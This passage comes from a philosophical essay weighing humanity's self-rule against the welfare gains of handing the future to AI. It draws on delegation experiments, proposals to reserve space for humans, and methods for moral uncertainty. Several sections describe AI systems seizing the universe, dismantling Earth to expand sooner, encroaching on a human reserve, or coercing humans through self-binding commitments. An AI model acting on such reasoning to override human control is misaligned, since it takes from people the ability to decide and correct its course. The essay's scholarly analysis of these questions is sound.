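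People also care about risk and about what the other player earns, so average earnings are only a rough guide. Bartling and colleagues therefore turned each principal's choices into pairs of lotteries. One lottery in each pair had the payoffs she would face if she kept control, and the other had those she would face if she delegated and the agent made exactly the minimum effort. Later in the experiment, without being told where the lotteries came from, she named the sure payment she would accept in place of each one. She had been indifferent between the two options during the game, so if she now priced the delegation lottery higher, the difference was what she had been willing to sacrifice for control.

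The 69 principals, mostly students in Zurich, priced the delegation lotteries 16.7% higher on average. About 83% of them put a positive value on control, and the average was positive in all ten games. Comparing average earnings, as in the example above, gives a smaller premium of 7.1%. Bartling and colleagues also tested other explanations. More loss-averse principals did not show larger premiums, and 91% of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their winnings themselves, so few seem to have believed their own involvement would bring luck.

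Five of the games were copies of the other five with every payoff and cost doubled. Doubling the stakes roughly doubled the premium in points, so people gave up about the same share of their earnings to stay in control.

The premium was also larger when the two players' interests were closer. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people feel more comfortable making decisions that also benefit someone else. Another possible reason is that the games with closer interests tended to offer larger payments. In two of the games, each player earned the same from either version of the project, so the principal had no reason to fear the agent's choice. Principals still gave up earnings on average to keep control, which shows that they did not want it only as protection against someone with different aims. People might therefore still want to decide even if a perfectly aligned AI removed the need for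 that protection.

### Individuals, pairs and disagreement

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne with 210 participants, in a paper with the same main title, *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. The 60 people who acted alone as principals showed an average premium of 17.0%, almost exactly the original figure.

Another 60 people acted as principals in pairs. Each pair could discuss its choices in an online chat and had to agree on every one. The average premium across all 30 pairs was 17.6%. It was 38.7% in the nine pairs where at least one member said afterwards that they had felt excluded or had given up at some point, and 8.6% in the pairs that got on well.

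This is only weak evidence that people value control most when they disagree about how to use it, because nine pairs is a very small sample and Buffat and colleagues later called this part of their analysis exploratory. The pairs in conflict also talked less before making their first proposals, so their choices may have been less careful.

Doubling the stakes raised the individuals' premium from 14.1% to 19.9% of the value of keeping control. In points, the premium rose to about 2.8 times its earlier size (2 × 19.9 ÷ 14.1). This is only weak evidence that the value of control grows faster than the stakes, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the true share were constant. Among the pairs that got on well, the share hardly changed.

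### Paying to choose between equally good options

In *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann (2023) removed any financial advantage from deciding. Her 107 participants in Hamburg first adjusted one of two lotteries until they considered both equally good. Later they could bid up to 20 points for the right to choose which one they would play. If they did not get the right, chance or another participant chose for them. Since they had rated the lotteries as equally good, the right to choose should have had no monetary value, yet they bid for it about half the time.

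Among the 95 people who bid at least once, the average bid was 4.62 points in the low-stakes rounds and 7.72 in the high-stakes rounds, where the possible final payoffs were twice as large. Bids rose by only 67% when the stakes doubled, so they fell from about 8.4% to 7.0% of the average payoff. The 20-point limit may have held down some of the higher bids. Meemann points out that a given bid costs less relative to what people stand to win when the stakes are high, which may explain some of the increase.

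Half of the rounds presented the same final payoffs as losses from an initial 250 points. In these rounds, a higher final payoff meant a smaller loss, so people were bidding more to control small losses than large ones. Meemann suggests that people wanted to shift responsibility for the decisions with the worst consequences. If so, the value they place on deciding may fall as the possible harm grows, whereas a defender of self-rule needs it to rise. Other studies she cites conflict. In one, most people preferred to make very important decisions themselves instead of leaving them to a random device, but in another, university applicants seemed to prefer leaving an important choice to chance.

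She also varied how much the two lotteries differed in their spread of outcomes. Bids averaged 6.57 points when one spread was much wider than the other and 5.77 when the spreads were similar, though the effect was clear only for losses.

Bids also depended on who would choose if the participant did not, at least for losses. For gains, people bid about as much to take the decision away from chance as from another person, which suggests that they mainly wanted to choose for themselves. For losses, the average bid was 4.46 points if chance would decide, 5.94 if another person would, and 7.46 if that person would also know the participant's attitude to risk. Knowing someone's attitude to risk should help in choosing well for them, but participants were, if anything, more reluctant to give up the choice to a person who knew theirs. Meemann's main analysis could not rule out that this difference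 was due to random variation.

An AI that knew people's preferences might provoke the same reluctance, or people might treat it more like chance. Meemann describes two earlier experiments that involved machines. In 2017, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that people gave up money to make their own choices rather than delegate them to a better-informed artificial adviser. In one version of a 2020 experiment, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux replaced the agent in the delegation game with a computer program. They concluded that people valued control mainly because they wanted to carry out their own decisions, and found little sign that people wanted power over others or independence from them. If the wish to carry out one's own decisions is what matters, people lose as much by handing a decision to an AI as by handing it to another person.

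### What each pattern would mean for the swamping argument

Suppose first that self-rule is worth a constant share, s, of the value of the human-directed future. If N people have average welfare w, self-rule is worth s × N × w. With a welfare gap of g, the AI-directed future is better when

N × g > s × N × w, which simplifies to g ÷ w > s.

The number of lives cancels out, as it does when self-rule has a fixed value for each person. The comparison then depends only on whether the relative gain exceeds s. If s is 16.7% and the average person in the human-directed future has one good life, AI direction must add more than 13 years' worth of welfare to an eighty-year life. If s is 7.1%, it must add nearly six years' worth. A tiny gain would again be too little, but the tenfold improvement that Adelstein expects would far exceed any premium in these experiments.

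If self-rule is instead worth a share of the difference between the two futures, its value is s × N × g, and the AI-directed future is better when N × g > s × N × g. This holds for every positive gap as long as s is below 100%, so a premium of 16.7% would never make self-rule the better choice. Bartling and colleagues doubled both the payoffs and the differences between them, so their comparison of stakes does not show whether people value deciding as a share of the whole or of the difference. Meemann's results favour a share of the whole, because her participants paid to choose between options they had rated as equally good, and a share of the difference between those options would have been zero.

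The table shows what happens if the value of self-rule grows at other rates. It assumes that self-rule is worth 10% of a future with 10¹⁰ good lives and applies each rate to larger futures. The last three columns show how much AI direction would have to improve the average life before it became better than self-rule.

| Value of self-rule when the stakes double | Closest experimental result | 10¹⁰ lives | 10¹⁴ lives | 10²⁴ lives |
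|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | None | 8 years | 7 hours | 2.5 millionths of a second |
| Rises by 67% | Meemann | 8 years | 9 months | 16 hours |
| Doubles | Bartling and colleagues | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| Rises to 2.8 times its size | Buffat and colleagues, individuals | 8 years | About 10 good lives | About a million good lives |

A value that rises by 67% with each doubling has no upper limit, which contradicts the swamping argument's second premise, that P is bounded. The argument still succeeds in the end, because welfare grows faster and the improvement needed keeps shrinking. It therefore doesn't need that premise, as long as procedural value grows more slowly than outcome value.

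If the value of deciding grew faster than the stakes, the argument would reverse, because a larger future would favour self-rule more strongly. But growth this fast would have to slow down somewhere, since it would soon imply that living under self-rule is worth a million times as much as everything else in a good life, which hardly anyone could believe.

### From laboratory earnings to humanity's future

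All of these rates come from a single doubling of small sums. In Zurich, the most a principal could win in one game, before paying for effort, ranged from about 11 to 34 Swiss francs. Going from 10¹⁰ lives to 10²⁴ takes about 47 doublings, so a small error in the rate compounds into a large one. If the value of self-rule rose by 90% with each doubling instead of 100%, the improvement needed in the largest future would fall from eight years to about nine months. An experiment with 69 principals cannot reliably distinguish those two rates.

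The participants also had far more control than a citizen has. A principal could keep her project whatever anyone else wanted, and each member of a pair in Cologne could block any joint choice, while one voter among eight billion can do neither. People who would give up a sixth of their earnings to run their own project might give up much less for a tiny share in running the world, or they might value belonging to a self-governing people for reasons that don't apply to any project.

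A more serious problem is that Meemann's participants paid for control with their own money, and the principals in the other experiments gave up their own earnings. A person is usually free to do that, just as someone may run a small business for less than they could earn as an employee. But if the present generation kept control of a future that AI would direct better, most of the loss would fall on people not yet born. Someone's willingness to sacrifice 17% of their own earnings to stay in charge does not show that they may sacrifice 17% of other people's welfare. The results would be more relevant if those later people also had a say and were willing to give up as much for it.

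Even a large and stable premium would show only what people want. Adelstein thinks it plausible that democratic participation matters only for its results. The experiments are evidence that people also care about deciding for other reasons, but people might be mistaken to do so. Buffat and colleagues, who write about organisations, treat the premium as a distortion, because a firm loses money when a manager keeps a decision that someone else would make better.

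Some reasons for wanting control also deserve no weight. Bartling and colleagues quote Adam Smith's lectures from the 1760s, in which he argued that a democracy of slaveholders would never abolish slavery because people love to dominate others. A slaveholder might well have paid a high premium to keep making decisions for his slaves, but that would not have justified letting him. The premium supports self-rule only to the extent that it comes from people's wish to run their own lives. Bartling and colleagues could not separate the attraction of being in charge from the dislike of being under someone else's authority, because in their game a principal who gave up control always came under another person's authority.

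## Dividing space between human choice and the best outcome

The principals in those experiments had one project each, so they could only keep it or hand it over. Space can be divided, so if people need just a small part of it to live as they choose, they could keep that part and let AI systems use the rest to do as much good as possible. People would then not have to sacrifice either human choice or the value of a better outcome for the other.

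### Three proposed divisions

Bostrom suggested a division of this kind in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose developers built an AI to do whatever is morally right, and morality required the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over suffering. The AI might convert everything within reach into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would probably die. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Haggstrom, 2014) quotes the alternative Bostrom prefers, in which humans and other animals would keep a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where their civilisations could last for billions of years, and a hundred billion other galaxies would be used to maximise pleasure.

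Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that are far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. For example, if the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. For someone who wants the most total welfare, the split is 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think that, from an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because advanced technology would make even 0.01% an immense fortune.

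In the essay he published as Bentham's Bulldog, Adelstein proposes giving humans unfettered control of the solar system and a "big slice" of other resources, though he doesn't say how big. AI systems would decide what happens everywhere else. He thinks most people care mainly about what happens near Earth, and that those who care little about the distant future will also care little about galaxies that take so long to reach.

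### What a reserve would cost

If outcome value grows in proportion to resources, the most a reserve can cost is its share of them. For one galaxy in a hundred billion, that is

1 ÷ 10¹¹ = 10⁻¹¹

of the total. The true fraction is probably a little larger, because galaxies that nobody can ever reach don't count. What matters is the region that Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the affectable universe. Ord puts it at about 20 billion galaxies, which makes the Milky Way 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the total.

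Haggstrom objects that these fractions, though they look negligible, are the wrong thing to measure, because setting the Milky Way aside changes nothing in any other galaxy. The choice is therefore between, say, 10²⁴ beings who thrive in the Milky Way and 10⁴⁵ who would be even happier there. He compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. He still shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve, and admits that he might accept the argument from fractions if he had to choose.

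The table applies his figure of 10⁴⁵ good lives per galaxy to a hundred billion galaxies, for a total of 10⁵⁶. It counts the solar system as one star out of 10²² and excludes both Adelstein's further slice and the value of the human lives in each reserve.

| Human reserve | Share of all resources | Good lives given up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% of everything | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁵² |
| The Milky Way | 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁴⁵ |
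| The solar system alone | 10⁻²² | 10³⁴ |

Earlier examples valued humanity's self-rule at 10¹² good lives. Reserving even the solar system for humans would mean giving up 10²² times as many. A reserve that gave up only 10¹² good lives would be 10⁻⁴⁴ of the total, and if every star were as heavy as the Sun, ten billion people would get about 20 grams of matter each. The swamping argument therefore applies to the reserve as well as to the whole universe, so someone who accepts all four of its premises cannot leave humans even their own planet for the sake of self-rule.

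The solar system may also be worth more than its share of matter, because expansion has to start here. *The Astronomical Sacrifice Dilemma* raises the possibility that even an AI with good values might disregard the welfare of everyone on Earth to settle the universe sooner. On the earlier assumption that a century's delay loses a ten-millionth of the future, a one-second delay loses about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of it, some 300,000 times the solar system's share of resources. If dismantling the Earth let the first ships leave a second earlier, an AI that cared only about total value would dismantle it. Reserving another star system for humanity would sacrifice less of the future, but few people would think of that as keeping their home.

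### Why someone who wants everything might accept less

Haggstrom imagines Bostrom alone at the keyboard, finishing the program that will decide the fate of the universe. A person in that position who leaves part of space to human choice gives up 10⁴⁵ lives and gets nothing in return. But if people disagree about how to use space and no one is sure to get their way, even someone who cares only about the total has a reason to compromise.

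Suppose that without a deal, one side will take everything and leave the other with nothing it values. Let h be the chance that this side is the one that wants all resources for humans. On Shulman and Bostrom's figures, a 0.01% share is worth 90% of a complete victory to that side, so it gains from the deal when h is below 0.9. The other side gets 99.99% of what it wants, so it gains when

0.9999 > 1 − h, which simplifies to h > 0.0001.

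Both sides should therefore prefer the deal when h is between 0.01% and 90%. If the reserve is the Milky Way, the lower limit falls to 10⁻¹¹. Haggstrom's large number no longer counts against the deal, because a 10⁻¹¹ chance of losing 10⁵⁶ lives is also an expected loss of 10⁴⁵ lives. But this reason to compromise disappears once the other side is certain to win, which is when humans would most need the reserve.

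Economists say there are gains from trade when two parties can both do better by cooperating. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies this idea to rivals for power who have different values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why these gains could be enormous in space. Many human wants are soon met. A second house, for example, adds less to a person's life than the first. But someone who wants there to be as much happiness as possible would value each additional galaxy as much as the last.

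Suppose humans and another side each start with half of every galaxy, and the humans care only about the Milky Way. If the humans trade their half of every other galaxy for the rest of the Milky Way, they get twice as much of what they care about. The other side goes from having 50% of what it wants to having all but a hundred-billionth of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar outcome, in which people with ordinary moral views build a utopia in the Milky Way and total utilitarians fill the other galaxies. The utilitarians might achieve this even as a small minority, because they want what the majority hardly values.

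The imagined bargains take place before anyone settles distant space, so people would be trading claims to galaxies that nobody had reached. Timing could matter a great deal, because people who are not yet rich might settle for a comfortable share. Once they had satisfied the wants that money can quickly satisfy, they might want more of the things they can never have enough of.

### When the bargain breaks down

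Forethought's essay lists selfish wants that grow with resources, such as twice as many years of bliss, thousands of copies of oneself, or a larger collection of galaxies than a rival's. It also notes that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn each year. This is weak evidence that wants never run out, because people may keep money they have no use for. On Forethought's podcast, Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed whether selfish wants would level off after advanced AI. This matters a great deal because, if both sides' wants grow in proportion to resources, moving a galaxy from one to the other usually helps one side as much as it hurts the other, so the two sides have little to gain from trading.

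Other people want only a modest amount for themselves but care what happens everywhere. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* describes a "humanity forever" view, on which a future run by AI successors might seem empty of everything we now value, however much moral reflection went into it. The opposing view is that a great future must differ radically from humanity today. People with these opposing views might still trade, but a reserve would not give those who hold the "humanity forever" view most of what they want. Adelstein concedes that many people would be horrified if the best use of distant space were to fill it with vast numbers of barely good lives.

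Bargaining also encourages threats. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats. If suffering counts as much as happiness, the value of the future falls by at most two percentage points. If suffering counts 100 times as much, in the worst case the remaining 99% cannot make up for the suffering, and the future is worse than nothing. Carrying out a threat could therefore lose far more value than setting aside any of the reserves.

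A region of space reserved for humans might need rules from outside. Shulman and Bostrom think that a compromise should limit anyone's ability to produce suffering very efficiently, even if that leaves humans somewhat worse off. Adelstein would accept serious moral errors near Earth if that meant getting the rest of space right. His version would give humans more freedom, including the freedom to torment digital minds inside their borders. Humans could agree to a ban on this and still govern themselves, as countries that sign treaties against torture do.

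### Territory without authority

Suppose the bargain works and humans hold the Milky Way securely. They would have room, wealth and safety, but it is less clear that they would rule themselves. Self-rule, as used so far, includes deciding what kinds of minds to create and which values the institutions of the distant future will serve. Humans would make those decisions for only one galaxy, while someone else made them for a hundred billion others.

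A small share of resources may be enough for humanity, but authority over its whole future can't be divided in the same way. If a developer buys all of a town except one family's house, the family still has everything it owned, but it may no longer have a say in what the town becomes, and a larger garden would not restore that say.

A defender of the reserve can answer that a people can govern itself without governing everywhere. Icelanders are no less free because Iceland does not rule Peru. If digital minds lived in the other galaxies and had a claim to self-rule, it would be wrong for humans to rule them.

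This is a good answer once those minds exist. But Icelanders never had the chance to decide who would live in Peru, whereas people alive today may be the first who can influence what will live in other galaxies, which are empty as far as anyone knows. Who or what should inherit nearly all of the reachable universe is the biggest decision humanity will ever face. If someone else makes it, humanity has lost its say in something larger than anything it could still decide inside the reserve, however comfortable life there is.

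How much the reserve protects depends on why self-rule matters. If it is secure, it may provide nearly all of what people value in self-rule if they mainly want no master in their daily lives, but much less if they think humanity should decide what its creations become.

The three proposals also differ in how much authority they give humans over the space or resources set aside for them. Bostrom's preserve is meant to meet human needs, which a benevolent AI could do while making every important decision inside it. Humans could receive a share of resources, such as Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01%, while someone else manages it for them. Only Adelstein's "unfettered control" plainly includes the right to decide, and it covers just a small region.

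### Who guards the boundary

A reader of *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* suggests that owning a resource has historically meant being able to steer its use and deter others from using it. The reader applies this to a scenario in which a superintelligence called Consensus-1 rules the Earth. Consensus-1 would limit one rival AI to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%, and leave the rest to be distributed through companies and markets. People might steer the use of their own share, but they would rely on Consensus-1 to deter others from using it, so they would keep it only as long as Consensus-1 continued to protect them.

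An agreed boundary and a procedure for changing it may not protect peoples in this position, because the stronger party can ignore both. In 1868, the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux and required three-quarters of their adult men to agree before the tribe gave up any land. After prospectors found gold there, Congress took the hills in 1877 with the signatures of only about a tenth of the men. When the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in 1980, the Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land.

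An AI that wanted the greatest total welfare would always have a motive to take the space reserved for humans, because by Haggstrom's figures the Milky Way could hold another 10⁴⁵ happy beings. Shulman and Bostrom say that describing a future in which humans and digital minds both do well is easier than stopping one group from trampling the other later. Democracy alone would not prevent this, because a majority of digital minds could rewrite the property laws that protected the reserve. One remedy Shulman and Bostrom suggest is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and would pass that wish on to the minds they design.

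They compare protecting humans to protecting other minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. But a protected group can still lack a say in its own future. A rhino in a well-run park may have everything it needs, but the wardens decide where it can live. The elderly are in a better position because they can also vote.

Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether it would be wrong to engineer digital minds to guarantee their consent. Many people would object if parents edited their children's genes to make them loyal. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a digital mind may have no natural default, so its designers must give it some preferences, and that a gentle preference for respecting humans need not cause it inner conflict. This may excuse the designers, but consent they built in is weaker evidence that the arrangement is fair. The same doubt would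 apply to humans in the reserve if AI tutors and advisers had taught every generation not to want anything beyond it.

### A division that humans choose

Two futures could divide space identically, with humans holding the Milky Way and AI systems holding everything else. In the first, humanity debated the division, could have refused it, and agreed. In the second, the AI systems seized the universe and left humans a galaxy out of kindness. The outcomes are equally valuable, but only the first satisfies the procedural claim that humanity should decide its own future. The second would still fail to satisfy it if the AI systems had left humans more space.

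If Bostrom or one company wrote the division of space into the first superintelligence, humanity would not be deciding its own future, because a few people would have chosen for everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that concentrated power also makes a good bargain less likely, because the few people in charge may not include anyone with the right moral views.

Agreement means little if refusing would leave one side with nothing. An AI that could irrevocably bind itself and prove it had done so might announce that it would reject any division that gave humans more than the solar system. Humans would then have to take the solar system or get nothing, so their acceptance would not show consent. A fair agreement probably has to come early, while humans can still say no, but that is also when they know least about what they are giving away. MacAskill and Moorhouse see one advantage in this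 ignorance, which is that people who don't yet know what they would want after long reflection may find it easier to agree on a fair process.

Whether later generations could revise the boundary is a harder problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make iron-clad contracts possible. Such a contract would protect the reserve from a stronger neighbour, but it would also bind every later human to an agreement they never made. If either side could reopen the contract, later generations would have more choice but less protection. Allowing only humans to reopen it would avoid both problems, provided someone could enforce that term against an AI civilisation with a hundred billion galaxies.

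Distance also limits how much people can revise their decisions, because nobody can recall ships already travelling to other galaxies at close to the speed of light. People could keep their options open by releasing space in stages, with each generation deciding about the next region. The table shows how much say humans would have under each arrangement.

| How the division comes about | Say over the rest of space | Say within the reserve |
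|---|---|---|
| AI systems impose it | None | As much as they allow |
| One company programs it | None for almost everyone | As much as the program allows |
| Humans agree to it once | One generation decides | Full, if the agreement holds |
| Humans release space in stages | Each generation decides until the last ships leave | Full, if the agreement holds |

Releasing space in stages delays its use instead of permanently reserving part of it for humans. If a century's delay forfeits a ten-millionth of the future, then a century of deliberation gives up 10,000 times as much as leaving humans the Milky Way, but only a thousandth as much as leaving them 0.01% of everything. At that rate, someone willing to give humans the 0.01% share could instead give them 100,000 years to decide what should happen to all of it. Safety could change this calculation. If waiting raised the risk of extinction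 by just 0.01 percentage points, the expected loss from that alone would equal the 0.01% share.

The voters might also refuse to divide space. Forethought's essay warns that a majority can ban something it hardly values even if a minority values it greatly, as most rich countries do with psychedelic drugs. A majority of humans could likewise forbid anyone to fill the other galaxies with happy digital minds, even if they had no plans for those galaxies themselves. If they are free to do this, nearly all of the future's possible value depends on a vote, but if they are not, someone else has imposed the division on them. Dividing space therefore satisfies both values only if humans would freely agree to it. Otherwise, the original conflict remains, with the same stakes on each side.

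## Deciding while unsure whether self-rule can be outweighed

Someone with a vote on how to use space might be unsure whether any amount of welfare could make up for losing self-rule. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. Unlike uncertainty about how well an AI would govern, it could remain even if people knew the exact outcome of each choice.

Suppose Nadia has the deciding vote on an irreversible hand-off. She is 99% confident in a self-rule view, on which self-rule is worth 10¹² good lives and the welfare gain from AI direction is worth nothing, because it would go to people who do not exist yet. She gives the other 1% to a welfare view, on which only total welfare counts. AI direction would improve the average life by g.

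### Weighting each view by its credence

Nadia could simply follow the view she finds most plausible, a rule known as My Favourite Theory. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, object that the rule depends on how finely people divide up theories. Nadia's self-rule view might come in 110 versions that differ only in detail, each with a credence of 0.9%. The welfare view would then be her favourite with a credence of only 1%. The rule also ignores stakes. If she were 60% confident that one option was slightly better and 40% confident that it was vastly worse, she would have to choose it.

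The main alternative is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which the book *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. Nadia multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory, adds the results, and chooses the option with the highest total. People often treat uncertainty about facts this way. Greaves and Ord give the example of locking a bicycle even when the chance of theft that day is below 5%, because losing the bicycle would be much worse than having to turn a key.

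For Nadia, keeping self-rule has an expected value of 0.99 × P, and hand-off has an expected gain of 0.01 × N × g. Hand-off is better when

0.01 × N × g > 0.99 × P, which simplifies to g > 99 × P ÷ N.

This is the swamping argument's formula with a threshold 99 times as high. The table compares the two thresholds, with smaller values given as parts of an eighty-year life.

| Future lives | Gap needed in the original argument | Gap needed at 1% credence |
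|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Nearly ten months | 79 years |
| 10²⁴ | A few thousandths of a second | A quarter of a second |
| 10⁴⁵ | 10⁻³³ of a good life | About 10⁻³¹ of a good life |

If humanity stays on Earth, Nadia's confidence in the self-rule view matters a great deal, because AI would have to improve the average life by almost the value of a whole good life. In the largest future her confidence hardly matters, because the required improvement is only 10⁻³¹ of a good life, which is less time than light takes to cross an atom. Becoming more confident in self-rule would hardly change this. If AI direction improved each life by 1%, hand-off would be better as long as her credence in the welfare view exceeded 10⁻³¹.

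Under this method, she should vote for hand-off at once, although she is 99% sure that it is a mistake, and even if she could learn for certain which view is right by delaying the settlement of space by one second. On the earlier assumption that a century's delay loses a ten-millionth of the future, one second loses about 3 × 10²⁸ good lives. At 1% credence, that is an expected loss of 3 × 10²⁶ lives, while the chance to keep self-rule is worth less than 10¹².

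### When one theory overpowers the rest

Greaves and Ord found the same pattern, which they call overpowering, among theories of population ethics. The theory that prevails is usually a member of the critical-level family other than the Total View. On theories in this family, an extra life is an improvement only if its welfare is above a certain level. For simplicity, their calculations use the Total View, on which an outcome's value is the sum of everyone's welfare. In one of their examples, humanity can expect to last another million years with seven billion people in each century. The present generation can lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. The expected benefit on the Total View is 99 times the net loss on a view that counts only people alive now, so a credence of about 1% in the Total View is enough to justify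 the sacrifice. In a similar example about settling 100,000 planets, a credence of one in 100 million is enough.

These figures assume that both theories place the same value on improving the life of someone already alive. Nadia's calculation makes a similar assumption by measuring both of her views in good lives. The general result holds for other exchange rates between theories, provided the rate stays the same as the population grows. It covers only theories that assign numerical values to outcomes and rank all of them without cycles. It concerns which outcomes are better, leaving aside any side constraints on how people may bring them about.

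The most important condition for self-rule is that no rival theory's objection grows without limit as the population does. A fixed P meets this condition, but a procedural value that grows with population does not. Suppose Nadia gave her 99% to a view on which self-rule is worth 2% of a good life to every future person. Hand-off would then be better only when

0.01 × N × g > 0.99 × N × 0.02, which simplifies to g > 1.98.

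The average life would have to improve by nearly the value of two good lives, however many people there were. Even a small credence in this growing value could protect self-rule. Suppose Nadia gave 98% credence to the fixed value, 1% to the growing value and 1% to the welfare view. In a very large future, the fixed value would hardly matter. The decision would depend almost entirely on the other two views, and hand-off would be better only if g exceeded about 2%.

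Critical-level theories complicate the result when hand-off changes the number of lives. The Total View is a critical-level theory with its level set at zero. Greaves and Ord show that splitting credence among several such theories has the same effect as holding one theory with an average level. If most of the AI-directed future's value came from vast numbers of barely good lives, and those lives fell below the average level, their number would count against hand-off.

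### Giving theories an equal say

The choice of exchange rate can decide the question before Nadia considers the arguments. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, illustrate this by comparing total utilitarianism with average utilitarianism, which values average welfare. If the two theories place the same value on differences between worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism determines nearly every real choice, even for someone who thinks it much less likely. If they place the same value on differences between worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism determines those choices.

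They suggest that theories with equal credence should have equal influence, so they rescale the theories until every theory's values have the same variance, a measure of how far values lie from their average. The simplest version considers only the options in front of Nadia. On the self-rule view, her options are worth P and 0, so each lies P ÷ 2 from their average. Dividing by that distance turns the values into 2 and 0. On the welfare view, the options differ by N × g, and the same step changes that difference to 2. Keeping self-rule now scores 0.99 × 2 = 1.98, and hand-off scores 0.01 × 2 = 0.02.

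N and g no longer appear, so Nadia keeps self-rule even if AI would make every life ten times as good. But this version implausibly treats every decision as equally important to every theory. Telling a lie, for example, may matter far more to a follower of Kant than to a utilitarian. This version can also lead people to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

For these reasons, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to equalise variance across all the decisions a person might face. Nadia would then hand over power only if the stakes of this decision, relative to those of other decisions, were more than 99 times as high on the welfare view as on the self-rule view. A larger future alone might not be enough, because it also raises the stakes of many other decisions on the welfare view. And on the self-rule view, whether to give up self-rule permanently must be among the most important decisions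 possible. Nadia would therefore probably not hand over power.

One problem with equalising variance is that nobody knows how values are spread across every possible decision. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not offering a practical procedure. But Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the method can also lead someone to make a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory they find at all plausible. It is also unclear why theories deserve an equal say, since a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. If hand-off would matter enormously on the welfare view, shrinking its importance seems to misdescribe what is at stake.

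### Voting and bargaining between theories

Another approach avoids exchange rates by imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. Bostrom suggested the idea, and Newberry and Ord (2021) develop it in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Nadia's parliament has 99 delegates for self-rule and one for welfare. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, but in fact the option with the most votes wins. The false belief gives the majority a reason to bargain with the minority.

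If the only options are to keep self-rule or give it up, the vote is 99 to 1 and Nadia keeps it. A larger future wouldn't give the welfare delegate more votes. But a compromise could change the result. Suppose humans could let AI systems direct 2% of the distant galaxies, and that this would lose 0.5% of the value of self-rule. The welfare delegate would prefer 2% of the possible gain to a 1% chance of all of it, and the self-rule delegates would rather lose 0.5% than face a 1% chance of losing everything, so all 100 would vote for the compromise.

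Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament's choices can be inconsistent. Suppose a person divides their credence equally among three theories, which rank human direction, shared direction and AI direction as follows:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Human | Shared | AI |
| Theory 2 | Shared | AI | Human |
| Theory 3 | AI | Human | Shared |

If the delegates vote on two options at a time, two-thirds choose human over shared direction, two-thirds choose shared over AI direction, and two-thirds choose AI over human direction, so each option loses to another. Nadia's lopsided parliament avoids this problem, but many people's would not. Results can also depend on which decisions the delegates consider together, because they can trade votes on minor matters for votes on major ones only if they are considering both. Considering every decision of a lifetime together would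 solve this, but no one could work out the result.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with the Nash bargaining solution, a formula from economics. For each option, Nadia works out how much better, according to each theory, it is than what would happen without an agreement. She raises each gain to the power of her credence in that theory, multiplies the results, and picks the option with the largest product.

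The options include lotteries. Suppose failure to agree would be as bad as hand-off on the self-rule view, and as bad as human direction on the welfare view. If Nadia keeps self-rule with probability x, the product is

(x × P)⁰·⁹⁹ × [(1 − x) × N × g]⁰·⁰¹.

This is largest when x is 0.99, whatever N and g are. Nadia should therefore hold a lottery with a 1% chance of permanently ending human self-rule. She would actually hold this lottery, unlike the one in the parliament. If each galaxy counted equally on both views, giving AI systems 1% of the galaxies would score the same as the lottery. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider that a fault, because people who want to split a donation between two causes rarely think it would be just as good to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum.

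Nadia also has to decide what would happen if the theories failed to agree. No fact settles this, because theories don't really negotiate, yet her choice can change the result. Suppose that, on the self-rule view, disagreement would be worse than hand-off by 200 times the value of self-rule, while on the welfare view it would be no worse than human direction. The formula would then choose hand-off outright, even though she gives the welfare view only 1% credence.

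Grouping decisions differently can change the result here too. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between funding work against extinction and funding help for homeless people. If she considers the choices separately, she should toss a coin for each, including the killing. If she considers them together, each theory can decide the choice that matters more by its standards, so she kills no one and funds the work against extinction. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness.

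### When a small credence forbids hand-off

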